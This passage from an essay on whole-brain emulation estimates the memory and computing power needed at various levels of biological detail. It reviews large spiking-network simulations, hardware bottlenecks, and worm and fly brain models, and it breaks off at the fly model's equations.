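Storing the strength of a synapse may take less than 4 bytes. Carlsmith cites a 2015 study that found at least 4.7 bits of information in the size of a synapse, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. At that precision, all the strengths would take up about 60 terabytes. But an emulation also has to record which neurons each synapse connects. An estimate from 2007 gives every synapse a 48-bit label, two 36-bit labels for the neurons on either side, and one byte for its state. The total is 16 bytes per synapse, or 1.6 petabytes for the brain, most of it used to record the connections.

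A brain simulation with random wiring doesn't have to store its connections. Eugene Izhikevich needed 10,000 terabytes to store the synapses in one of his simulations and didn't have it, so he had the program regenerate the anatomy at every time step. An emulation can't do this because its wiring comes from measurements of a particular brain, and no short formula will reproduce it. So a randomly wired network of human size can run on a machine with too little memory for an emulation of the same size.

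More detailed models store more numbers for each synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues quote the roadmap's storage figures as ranging from 5 × 10^15 bits, or about 600 terabytes, to 1.12 × 10^28 bits.

### The cost of more detail

In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain at several levels of detail, and most of the spread in their figures comes from the choice of level. Zanichelli and colleagues give the roadmap's range as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's account of the roadmap's table also includes a more detailed level, at 10^43 FLOP/s, which would simulate the random behaviour of single molecules.

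Zanichelli and colleagues worked out two scenarios of their own. The simpler one has point neurons, as in the estimate above, and synapses whose effect rises and fades gradually after each spike. The more complex one divides each neuron into five parts, and each part follows the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how ion channels open and close to produce a spike. Its synapses also have a limited supply of transmitter, which runs down with heavy use and refills within seconds.

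The Hodgkin–Huxley equations take from a few hundred to over a thousand operations per simulated millisecond for each part of a neuron. If each neuron is divided into five parts, and each part takes 300 to 1,200 operations, simulating 86 billion neurons in real time would need about 10^17 to 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, not counting the synapses. Some models divide each neuron into hundreds of parts, and with 500 parts the total would be a hundred times higher.

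| What the model tracks | Whose estimate | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^15 |
| Point neurons, event-driven synapses | worked estimate above | 4 × 10^14 to 3.5 × 10^15 |
| Five-part neurons, without synapses | calculated from costs in Zanichelli and colleagues | 10^17 to 5 × 10^17 |
| Spiking neurons (level 4) | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^18 |
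| Ion channels and currents (level 5) | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of chemicals (level 6) | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^43 |

The computing power needed at a given level depends on how finely the modeller divides each cell and how often the simulation updates it. The five-part neurons have ion channels, as level 5 requires, but simulating them takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power that the roadmap gives for level 5.

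### Which biological unknowns matter most

Simulating a process takes a lot of computing power if it happens quickly and separately at every synapse. A process that is slow or shared by many cells may take little computing power, even if it is important to the brain.

Simulating dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs, could greatly increase the computing power required. Point-neuron models leave them out, but a real branch can respond much more strongly when neighbouring synapses are active together. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) counts synaptic events and gets only 10^9 FLOP/s for a fruit fly and 10^10 for a honeybee. It also warns that such counts ignore the computing inside neurons, and that integrate-and-fire models are almost certainly too simple.

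Experiments give mixed evidence about how simple a model of a neuron can be. In tests that Carlsmith collected, an integrate-and-fire model predicted about 60% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, the most common type of neuron in the cortex, and 82% of those of an interneuron. But the experimenters injected current directly into the cells, so the tests provided little evidence about how dendrites combine thousands of inputs. Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018) included dendrites and reached over 90% accuracy by adding up the inputs and applying a single non-linear step to the total. For a different type of pyramidal cell, Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) used an artificial neural network seven layers deep. Both groups were predicting the output of a detailed computer model of a neuron, because nobody can record every input to a living one. If every neuron in the brain needed its own network running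 at 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s, the total would be about 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP/s.

Learning also happens at the synapses, so it too could take a lot of computing power. Neither of the 2025 scenarios includes lasting changes in synapse strength, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that the resulting emulations could not form new memories. Simple learning rules would add little computation. One common rule strengthens a synapse if a spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens it if the order is reversed. A program needs to apply this rule only when one of the two neurons fires, which about doubles the number of events. For slow chemical changes, the program can use longer time steps. Updating 10^14 synapses once per second, with 100 operations each, takes 10^16 FLOP/s. Learning would take much more computing power if the chemistry of a synapse changes quickly between spikes in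 a way that no formula summarises, because the program would have to go back to updating every synapse at every step.

Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that change how whole groups of neurons behave. They often spread through the tissue, so a program might need only one concentration for each small region, which takes very little computation. Finding out which receptors each neuron has and what they do is harder. Neuromodulators therefore add far more to what researchers must learn than to the computing power they need. The same may be true of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which keep neurons healthy and may also take part in signalling. The brain has about 85 billion non-neuronal cells, roughly as many as it has neurons, so even if each took as much computation as a neuron, they would only double the computing power needed for the neurons themselves.

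Having to simulate molecules would increase the computing power needed more than anything else. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated that a real-time molecular simulation of the brain would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. Even on specialised machines, simulations that follow the individual atoms of an ion channel cover at most a few microseconds, while the channel may take milliseconds to open. Zanichelli and colleagues expect emulation projects to use such simulations only to find better equations for larger parts, rather than to run a brain.

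Copying a brain in detail could take more computing than the brain itself does. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and Sandberg calculated from this physical limit that a brain running on 20 watts can perform at most about 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. A level 6 emulation would need 10^25 FLOP/s because the computer has to calculate every chemical reaction, including those that make no difference to what the brain does. The brain's energy use therefore limits how much computing it should take to match the brain's abilities, but not how much a detailed copy would take.

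### Whether a brain has a level to copy

Computers have scale separation because engineers design them in layers. In 2009 a post on Futurisms, a blog of The New Atlantis, argued that brain emulation assumes the brain has such layers too. A computer's designer decides which of its physical properties matter. If the machine stores symbols as magnetic marks on a tape, the tape's colour doesn't matter, but it would if the marks were painted. Because the brain wasn't designed, no one has a list of the properties that an emulation can leave out.

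A stronger version comes from the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), she asks whether any description of the brain is both complete enough to account for everything the brain has been seen to do and simple enough to run on something other than living cells. She thinks probably not, for a reason to do with energy. A person signalling with one arm could use only two positions, up and down, and each signal would carry one bit. Using every angle would carry more information with the same arm, but the signals would be easier to misread and harder to transfer to some other object. Brains use a lot of energy, so Chirimuuta expects evolution to have used as many of the physical properties of cells as it could, which would leave few details that an emulation could safely ignore.

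If she is right, models at levels 4 and 5 will leave out too much, and more detailed models will need more computing power than is available, so there will be no hardware overhang.

The usual reply is that brains work despite their noise, and Sandberg and Bostrom made the same point about chaos. A physicist who commented on the Futurisms post wrote that exact biological detail can't matter because neurons are so unreliable. There is good evidence that they are unreliable. At some synapses, a spike has less than a 10% chance of releasing any transmitter. When Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman altered one spike in a large simulation, the firing pattern across the whole network was different within half a second. Chance events shift spikes in real brains too, so most thinking presumably doesn't depend on the exact pattern. But some brain functions do depend on precise timing. Barn owls, for example,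 locate sounds using differences in spike timing of a millisecond or less.

But the post had already addressed this. Errors might cancel out, or they might build up, as they do in a processor that regularly makes small mistakes, and nobody knew which details were part of the noise. Noise limits how precisely an emulation needs to record a quantity, but it doesn't show which quantities to record. An emulation might need the concentration of some chemical only to the nearest 10%, and could still fail without it.

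Carlsmith's way of choosing what to model offers a better reply. Whatever happens inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry, even if the cell uses that chemistry to produce them. This approach doesn't require the brain to have layers like a computer's, but somebody must find a rule that predicts a cell's output from its input with little computation, and Chirimuuta's argument gives a reason to expect that the rule will be complicated.

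Chirimuuta probably overestimates the brain's efficiency. Evolution can only modify what already exists, and cells need much of their chemistry to stay alive, so some of that chemistry may contribute nothing to thought. She also acknowledges in a footnote that an extremely simplified model of the cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. She doesn't estimate how much computing power the necessary detail would take. She infers that it would be out of reach because even much simpler networks of brain size take a lot of computing power to run, but this shows only that the requirement would be high.

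### Judging the hardware without knowing the level

Without knowing how much detail an emulation needs, nobody can know whether the hardware is sufficient. But people can still make useful conditional statements about whether it would be sufficient for a given level of detail.

If point neurons with simple synapses are enough, the arithmetic takes between about 10^15 and 10^18 FLOP/s, depending on the program. If an emulation has to track chemical concentrations throughout the cell, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that it would take 10^25 FLOP/s. Showing that a level of detail is sufficient is easier than finding the lowest level that would work. Someone who built a working emulation with ion channels would have shown that its hardware was enough, even if a simpler model would also have worked.

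More detailed simulations inspire more confidence that they would behave like a brain, but they also need more computing power. Few scientists would doubt a simulation of every molecule, but nobody will have the computers to run one. Very large computers could run models of point neurons, but many neuroscientists doubt that these models are adequate. According to Carlsmith, experts often differ in where they put the burden of proof. Some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is needed, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that anything can be left out. Because there is so little evidence either way, their answers depend largely on where they start.

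The participants in the 2007 workshop mostly chose levels 4 to 6, which run from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. If prices kept falling tenfold every four years, the rate Grace reported, it would take 28 years to cover that 10^7-fold difference. So if the workshop was right about the levels, the date of affordable hardware would be uncertain by about three decades. Experiments on animals with small nervous systems could narrow that range, but they are part of the research that an emulation needs, so an overhang could exist for years before anyone could show that it did.

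All these figures are for running a finished model. Zanichelli and colleagues leave out the computing needed to fit a model to measurements, because they found no reliable way to estimate it. Fitting usually means running the model many times with different parameter values, so it could take much more computing than running it once. In AI, the difference can be a factor of a billion. Carlsmith describes an image classifier that needs about 10^10 operations to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train. If brain models are anything like this, a computer that could run an emulation in real time might still be much too slow to help make one.

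## Do present machines have enough?

Researchers have already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. These networks used the simplest kind of spiking neuron, and a program generated their wiring at random from rough statistics. Every run with a reported speed was at least 65 times slower than a brain. A present-day supercomputer could therefore probably run a simple emulation slowly, if somebody had the data for one. Faster or more detailed emulations would usually be limited by memory and the links between chips before they were limited by arithmetic.

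### The largest runs

The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons in 10% of its mass. Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020), in *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, built a model of it with 68 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They ran it on all 82,944 nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer) of Japan's K computer, which had a peak speed of 1.13 × 10^16 FLOP/s. One second of activity took 578 seconds to compute. The cerebellum suited the machine unusually well because its structure repeats like tiles and most of its connections are short, so each node had to exchange spikes only with its neighbours.

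The team took the probability of a connection between two types of cell from published anatomy and let the program choose the individual connections. Most types of cell fired at about the rates measured in rodents, but Golgi cells, which inhibit the far more numerous granule cells, fired 0.1 times per second, compared with 2 to 25 times in the animals. The model also produced plausible firing patterns for a reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene. Animals adjust this reflex with practice, but the model couldn't because the simulator had no rule for changing synapses.

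Smaller models have run faster. *Towards the Simulation of a Realistic Large-Scale Spiking Network* mentions a simulation of a cat's cerebellum, with more than a billion neurons, that ran in real time on 1,280 specialised processors.

Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, simulated the whole brain with 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. They call the model the Digital Brain. It is also known as the Digital Twin Brain, after the platform described in *Digital Twin Brain* (2023). Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired about 7 times per second, and 119 seconds when they fired about 30 times per second, because the program had more spikes to deliver.

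These speeds depend on generous simplifications. The program updated its neurons every millisecond, while the K computer model used steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Over one simulated second, the neurons' voltages differed by about 5% from those in a run with much finer steps, and the error grows in longer runs. Neurons averaged 100 inputs in the cerebellum and 1,000 elsewhere, although Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the real number can be as high as 10,000. These averages give 23.9 trillion connections, almost exactly half the reported number of synapses. The reported number may count each connection twice, once for each of two types of receptor.

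A model of the mouse cortex has far fewer neurons but describes each one in much more detail, as a branching cell divided into many compartments. It has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), an announcement from the Japanese institute RIKEN. The University of Electro-Communications (2025), one of the partners, cites a conference paper that puts the number of neurons at 9 million. The Allen Institute's piece, which has the same title as RIKEN's, describes a simulation of the cortex at rest. The simulation ran on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. Each simulated second took about 32 seconds of computing, according to a blog post by Liarokapis (2025), *Simulation of How Brain Works*.

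*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the run with the most synapses. It simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The main stage of the computation took about 2,900 seconds, but the paper doesn't give the length of brain activity simulated in that time, so nobody can work out the real-time factor.

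They also did little to check the model against a brain. They plotted the spikes of 5,638 simulated neurons from the part of the cortex that handles touch, once with settings meant to represent epilepsy and once with normal settings. The epileptic activity looked more irregular and clustered, but they didn't compare either plot numerically with recordings. They also acknowledged an apparent mismatch between the model's output and functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

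| Run | Size | Neuron model | Machine | Real-time factor | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale cerebellum (2020) | 68 billion neurons | point | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 578 | random, using probabilities from published anatomy |
| Digital Brain (2022) | 86 billion neurons, 47.8 trillion synapses | point | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 | random, using brain scans of one person |
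| Mouse cortex (2025) | about 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses | multi-compartment | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | about 32, according to a blog post | databases of mouse cell types and connections |
| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion neurons, 100 trillion synapses | point | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | not reported | random, using brain scans |

### Wiring from brain scans

No scanner can show the individual synapses of a living person. An MRI scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and the Digital Brain has 23,863 of them. Lu and colleagues gave each voxel neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They estimated how strongly the voxels are connected using diffusion imaging, which tracks water moving along bundles of nerve fibres. The program then drew the individual connections at random, making them more likely between strongly connected voxels. CerebroSim's wiring comes from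 much the same procedure, with the strength and delay of each synapse drawn from a bell curve.

The scans contain very little information compared with the wiring. An average voxel in the Digital Brain's cortex contains about 830,000 neurons, and one in its cerebellum about 43 million. Only 0.72% of the possible pairs of voxels have any measured connection, which leaves about 4.1 million numbers to describe the long-range wiring of a network with 47.8 trillion synapses. The scans also don't show which way signals travel. A network generated with a different random seed would fit the scans equally well but share hardly any individual connections with the original.

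The mouse cortex model has better sources. ScienceBlog's *A Virtual Mouse Brain Lights Up a New Frontier* names the Allen Cell Types Database and the Allen Connectivity Atlas, which describe the kinds of neuron in a mouse and how its brain regions connect. But these are still far less detailed than a synapse-by-synapse map of one mouse's brain.

Lu and colleagues compared the Digital Brain with the person they had scanned, who was the paper's corresponding author. With the subject at rest, the model's fMRI signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with his. But the team had adjusted the strengths of the model's synapses as it ran so that it would follow those same signals. They also did the fitting on a network of only 200 million neurons, and found that larger networks with the same statistics gave much the same signals. This similarity reduces the computation needed for fitting, but it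 also means that fMRI can barely distinguish 200 million neurons from 86 billion, so a good match reveals almost nothing about individual cells.

The team also tested the model on a task in which he rated how pleasant pictures were. They fed signals derived from his scans into the model's visual area and compared activity elsewhere in the model with his. The average correlation across the brain was 0.53, falling to 0.35 in the brainstem. Ratings predicted from the model's activity correlated at 0.575 with his real ones over 30 trials. This is a better test than the resting scan because most of the model had to produce its own response, but the model still received part of his brain's reaction to each picture as input.

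Runs like these can show that a machine is able to store a network of this size and deliver its spikes. They can also help with questions about averages, such as how the firing of a large population of neurons changes when inhibition weakens. They can't show that a model has somebody's memories or skills, because the data never included the particular synapses that may store them.

### The projection for JUPITER

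Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues describe software that stores every synapse individually, which they say the Digital Brain does not do (*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, 2025). They estimate that on JUPITER, a new supercomputer in Germany, it could simulate 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the size of the human cortex.

The largest network run in the study had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, wired entirely at random, and used 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. For bigger networks, four GPUs each built their own share as if thousands of others were building the rest. This gave estimates of memory and construction time, but no spikes travelled between the parts.

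The memory estimate is believable. According to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), JUPITER has 23,536 GPUs with 96 gigabytes of fast memory each, or about 2.3 petabytes in total. That allows 23 bytes for each of 100 trillion synapses, close to the Leonardo run's figure of about 25 bytes of GPU memory per synapse. The speed of such a large run is much harder to predict from a test that left out most of the network.

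Nobody seems to have published a full-size run on JUPITER since. The machine was still not quite finished in 2026, when *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) reported that about 5,200 of JUPITER's 5,884 nodes were available.

The software currently generates a new network before each run, which would also be a practical problem for someone with a real connectome. Golosio and colleagues list efficient loading of a complete connectome from a file as future work.

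### Why most of the arithmetic goes unused

CerebroSim sustained 24.44 petaflop/s. The nodes it used have a combined peak of about 2,220 petaflop/s, so roughly 99% of their arithmetic capacity went unused.

Most of the work in a simulation of point neurons is fetching data from memory. When a spike arrives, the program looks up which neurons it reaches, how strongly and after what delay, then does very little arithmetic with each result. Suppose each synapse takes 8 bytes of data and one addition. A LineShine node can read about 8 terabytes per second from its fastest memory, enough for 10^12 synapses per second. It would then do 10^12 additions per second, under 1% of its peak of 1.2 × 10^14 operations per second, so faster processors wouldn't help. This is close to what CerebroSim achieved, though the agreement is partly luck, because the real program also has to update its neurons.

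Memory speed also affects the choice between the two kinds of program in the previous section. A time-stepped program for 100 trillion synapses must read 4 × 10^18 bytes for each simulated second. The 18,432 nodes together can read about 1.5 × 10^17 bytes per second, so the program would run at least 27 times slower than real time. An event-driven program reading 16 bytes per synapse would need only about 1% of that reading speed. In theory it could run in real time, but the synapses it needs are scattered across memory, and reading scattered data is far slower than reading long blocks.

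The links between nodes are another problem. A neuron's targets may be on thousands of nodes, and each message about a spike is tiny. In CerebroSim, each of the roughly 295,000 processes had to send spikes to an average of about 19,000 others, in messages averaging 357 bytes. Network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes. Feng and colleagues calculate that if a link needs 8-kilobyte packets to reach full speed, messages of this size would use only about 4.4% of its capacity.

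Their remedy uses the time a spike takes to travel along a nerve fibre. The program doesn't have to deliver the spike immediately, so it can bundle it with others going the same way and send them while the processors are busy with something else. The whole program ran between 59% and 262% faster than with standard communication methods.

Chip makers have sped up arithmetic much more than the movement of data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, about every two years peak processing speed has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, that comes to about 59,000-fold for processing speed, 110-fold for memory bandwidth and 29-fold for bandwidth between chips. Memory capacity has also lagged behind processing speed. The Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004. El Capitan, an American supercomputer,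 now has about 540 times as much and over 42,000 times the processing speed.

These rates weaken the case for expecting the hardware first. If the bandwidth of brain recording kept growing at its rate since 2008, it would rise about 225-fold in twenty years, more than memory bandwidth or the bandwidth of links between chips. A builder can get more total bandwidth by buying more chips, and AI companies have bought many. But spreading a brain over more chips means more of its spikes have to travel between them. When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain on 9,216 nodes, they kept 93% of the ideal speed-up. On 18,432 nodes this fell to 71%, because the processors had too little work to do while they waited for messages.

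### Chips with memory beside the processors

Neuromorphic chips are processors that imitate some features of the brain. They usually keep memory next to the circuits that use it, and many compute only when a spike arrives. IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014, has a million neurons and 256 million synapses on a chip. Intel's Hala Point, a system installed at Sandia National Laboratories, has over 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 Hala Points to match the number of neurons in a human brain, but about 780 to reach 100 trillion synapses.

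These machines save time and energy partly by restricting the model. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) includes among its examples TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi chips, which limit the precision of synaptic strengths, the delays and the behaviour of neurons. SpiNNaker, another neuromorphic machine, was designed for time steps of one millisecond. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it at first ran a standard test circuit 20 times slower than real time, and it reached real time only after researchers rearranged the work to suit that circuit. Such restrictions may be acceptable for a robot or a speech recogniser, but an emulation has to use whatever rules the brain's neurons follow, and nobody yet knows whether these machines can run them.

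Schöfmann and colleagues got round this with more flexible processors, made by Graphcore for machine learning, which also have memory beside each core. The test circuit represents a square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. It ran 22.7 times faster than real time on four processors, but at most 15.6 times faster on eight.

Memory that close to a processor is fast, but there is little of it. At the same density, 100 trillion synapses would need about 1.3 million of these processors. The result is good evidence that moving data is what slows these simulations down, but it doesn't offer a practical way to run a whole brain.

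### AI clusters

The largest computers now belong to AI companies, and most of these machines don't appear in the usual supercomputer rankings. Zanichelli and colleagues discuss Colossus, which xAI built with 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Its theoretical peak was over 100 exaflop/s (10^20 FLOP/s) using 16-bit numbers, and xAI planned to double its size. These figures are from 2024, so they are best treated as a minimum for the largest clusters of 2026.

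Colossus can do far more arithmetic per second than point neurons need, which the previous section estimated at no more than 3.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for an event-driven program and about 10^18 for a time-stepped one. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a cluster like Colossus could also run their more complex scenario, which models each neuron in five parts, if the links between chips don't limit its speed too much, but they warn that the links may well do so.

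An AI cluster's peak speed is probably an even worse guide to how fast it could simulate a brain than a supercomputer's is. Training a language model mostly involves multiplying large blocks of numbers, so the chips can reuse each number many times after fetching it and exchange results in large, regular batches. Engineers have also spent a decade making AI training efficient across thousands of chips, while most neuroscientists who use GPUs still work with one or a few. To run the time-stepped program in real time, Colossus would have to reach 1% of its peak speed. CerebroSim reached about 1% of peak, but on processors with much more memory bandwidth relative to their peak speed.

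Simulating more detailed neurons would take much more computing power. Feng and colleagues report an estimated 7.31 petaflop/s for the mouse cortex simulation run on Fugaku. If that run was 32 times slower than real time, running it in real time would have taken about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A human brain has nearly 4,000 times as many synapses as the model and nearly 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating it in the same detail would take around 10^21 FLOP/s, about ten times the peak of Colossus. A program that achieved only 1% of that peak would run about a thousand times slower than real time. This calculation is crude, partly because most human neurons are small granule cells in the cerebellum, which may need fewer compartments than the mouse's cortical cells.

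### When the hardware is enough

The answer depends on the level of detail, whether the synapses change, and how long people are willing to wait. The table assumes that somebody already has the measurements.

| What the emulation needs | Present hardware |
|---|---|
| Point neurons and fixed synapses, about 100 times slower than real time | Enough, since runs of this size exist |
| The same model in real time | Enough arithmetic, but nobody has shown that memory and the links can keep up |
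| Point neurons with synapses that learn | Probably enough if slow speeds are acceptable, but neither whole-brain run included learning |
| Neurons in five parts | Perhaps enough on one of the largest AI clusters |
| Neurons as detailed as those in the mouse cortex model | Too little for real time by a factor of at least ten, and more likely about a thousand |
| Chemical concentrations throughout each cell (level 6) | Too little by a factor of about 100,000, even at peak speed |

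Researchers could still test whether an emulation worked if it ran 100 times slower than a brain. An hour of behaviour would take about four days to compute, and they could compare that behaviour with the original animal's or person's. The emulation would be impractical for anything that depends on long experience, because simulating a year would take a century.

Models with fixed synapses also understate how much memory an emulation would need. Feng and colleagues developed a method that, like Izhikevich's, regenerates the synapses of a random network instead of storing them. In a test on 144 nodes, this reduced memory use to 21.8% of the ordinary amount, while a more efficient index that still stored every synapse reduced it to 65%. They don't say whether the full-size run used the method. An emulation couldn't use it, and neither could any model that learns, because changes in synapse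 strength have to be stored. On these figures, storing real wiring would take about three times as much memory as regenerating random wiring.

That much memory exists. The previous section's estimate for storing the connections and state of every synapse was 1.6 petabytes, and the nodes used in the CerebroSim run have about 10.6 petabytes in total, though only about a ninth of that is fast memory.

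Memory would limit the number of copies much more than processing speed would. Colossus is fast enough to run nearly 30,000 point-neuron emulations in real time, even at the top of the event-driven estimate. But its GPUs have 80 gigabytes of fast memory each, or 8 petabytes in total, which is enough for only five emulations.

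## What do the worm, the fly and the zebrafish show?

Nobody can tell whether today's computers are powerful enough to emulate a human brain until researchers know how much detail is necessary. For very small animals, computing power is hardly in doubt. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, and the roundworm *C. elegans* has 302. He thinks consumer gaming hardware could now run a fruit fly's brain. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), Wang, Theilman and colleagues fitted a model of the whole fly brain onto 12 of Intel's neuromorphic chips, where it ran orders of magnitude faster than on conventional hardware.

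More detailed models don't change this much for the worm. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for level 6, which tracks chemical concentrations, is about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s for each human neuron. At that rate, the worm's 302 neurons would need 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, less than 2% of the peak speed of the nodes that ran CerebroSim. The total is probably too high, because worm neurons have far fewer synapses than human ones.

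For about forty years, computers have been powerful enough to simulate the worm's nervous system at the level of simple neurons. If nobody can emulate a worm despite this hardware overhang, something other than computing power must be missing. Small animals are therefore the clearest test of how much knowledge an emulation needs and how hard that knowledge is to get.

Each of the three animals lacks something different. The table gives the state of the data in late 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

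| Animal | Neurons | Wiring maps | Recordings that separate single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | about 300 | about ten | about half the neurons, at 1.7 images per second |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brains imaged, human checking unfinished | 70,000 to 80,000 neurons, at about one image per second |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete | roughly the upper third of the brain, at 8 to 12 images per second |

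### The worm

White and colleagues spent about 15 years on the worm's wiring diagram, which they published in 1986. They tried to trace the neurons with a computer, but it had only 64 kilobytes of memory, so they instead followed each neuron through printed micrographs with coloured pens. A lack of computing power therefore slowed the mapping, even though the mapped network was small enough for computers of the day to simulate. The diagram had about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. It was a composite of several animals, including a larva and a male.

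The later maps only partly confirm researchers' usual description of the worm's nervous system as nearly the same in every individual. The same neurons tend to touch each other, but as many as 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. A model could use an approximate map if these differences hardly affect behaviour. Otherwise, a modeller would need the wiring and the activity of the same worm.

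Like other maps made by electron microscopy, the worm's wiring diagram shows little about how strong a synapse is, or whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell. Most of the worm's neurons probably don't spike but signal with gradual changes in voltage, so the integrate-and-fire model describes them poorly. To measure a neuron's electrical properties directly, an experimenter has to cut through the worm's tough outer layer, hold the animal still and attach an electrode to one cell, or at most a few. Zanichelli and colleagues report that modellers still lack many of these measurements for large parts of the nervous system.

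A neuron can also affect cells it has no synapse with by releasing neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules. The worm makes over 300 of them, and researchers have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairings. Neuropeptides usually act slowly, but some take effect within seconds. No worm simulation includes them, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

Randi and colleagues (2023) tested directly how well the wiring predicts the signals. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the anatomy predicted. Many of the fast effects depended on the small packets in which neurons store neuropeptides, so signalling outside the synapses probably explains much of the mismatch. This is the best evidence that a wiring map alone isn't enough for the worm. A model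 that added the correct synaptic strengths and the peptides to the map might still predict the signals well.

Recordings of normal activity could supply some of the missing numbers, but they cover too few neurons for too short a time. Atanas and colleagues (2023) followed about 150 head neurons in each of roughly 60 freely moving worms, for 16 minutes per worm. Nobody has recorded 90% of a worm's neurons at once. Microscopes can follow a million neurons in a mouse, but a crawling worm is difficult to record. According to Schons, its head moves nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

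Simeon and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the activity without any wiring data. They combined recordings from 284 worms and trained artificial neural networks on the first half of each recording to predict the second half. The networks could predict about 20 to 30 steps of 0.7 seconds each. For the type of network that gained most from extra data, doubling the data cut the error by about 36%. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate from this trend that predicting 180 steps (about two minutes) would take thirty times as much data, from roughly 8,400 worms.

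That estimate may be optimistic. Thirty times as much data is nearly five doublings, which would divide the error by about nine, and 180 steps is nine times 20. So the estimate seems to depend on predictions lasting nine times longer when the error is nine times smaller. In a chaotic system, where small errors grow exponentially, each halving of the error extends the predictions by only the same few seconds. Even a network that predicted well would be a simulation in the strict sense, because its internal workings wouldn't be the worm's.

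### Worm models with bodies

The best-known attempt to simulate the worm from its parts is OpenWorm, an open-science project that began in 2011. Its neuron models range from simple integrate-and-fire neurons to cells with many compartments and ion channels, and they drive a simulated body with muscles. Experimenters had studied only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project used values from related channels in other animals. The simulated worm can crawl, but it doesn't learn. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals go only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't respond to what it touches or smells.

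BAAIWorm, a model that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, closes this loop. It has 136 detailed neurons with 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles that zigzags towards an attractive chemical, much as a real worm does. The team checked five of the model neurons against electrode recordings and assigned values to the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. They used an optimisation program to set the properties of the synapses so that the network's activity would resemble recordings from real worms. The resemblance is close, but it mainly shows that the optimisation worked, since many other sets of synapses might fit the same recordings. Zigzagging towards a chemical is also only one of a worm's behaviours, which include sleeping, searching for food and learning to avoid a smell.

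Finding the right set of synapses would take experiments that switch neurons on and off. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed doing this systematically to work out how every neuron in the worm turns its inputs into outputs. They expect the experiments to take thousands of hours. Zanichelli and colleagues could find no public budget or detailed figures for the project.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

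The fly's wiring map is much newer than the worm's, and modellers have done more with it. Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of the adult brain from the FlyWire connectome, using more than 127,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. They gave all the neurons the same simple equations. Wang and colleagues, who copied the model for their chips, describe each neuron with a voltage v, measured from its resting level, and an input g that fades after each incoming spike:

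dv/dt = (g − v) / 20 ms,  dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

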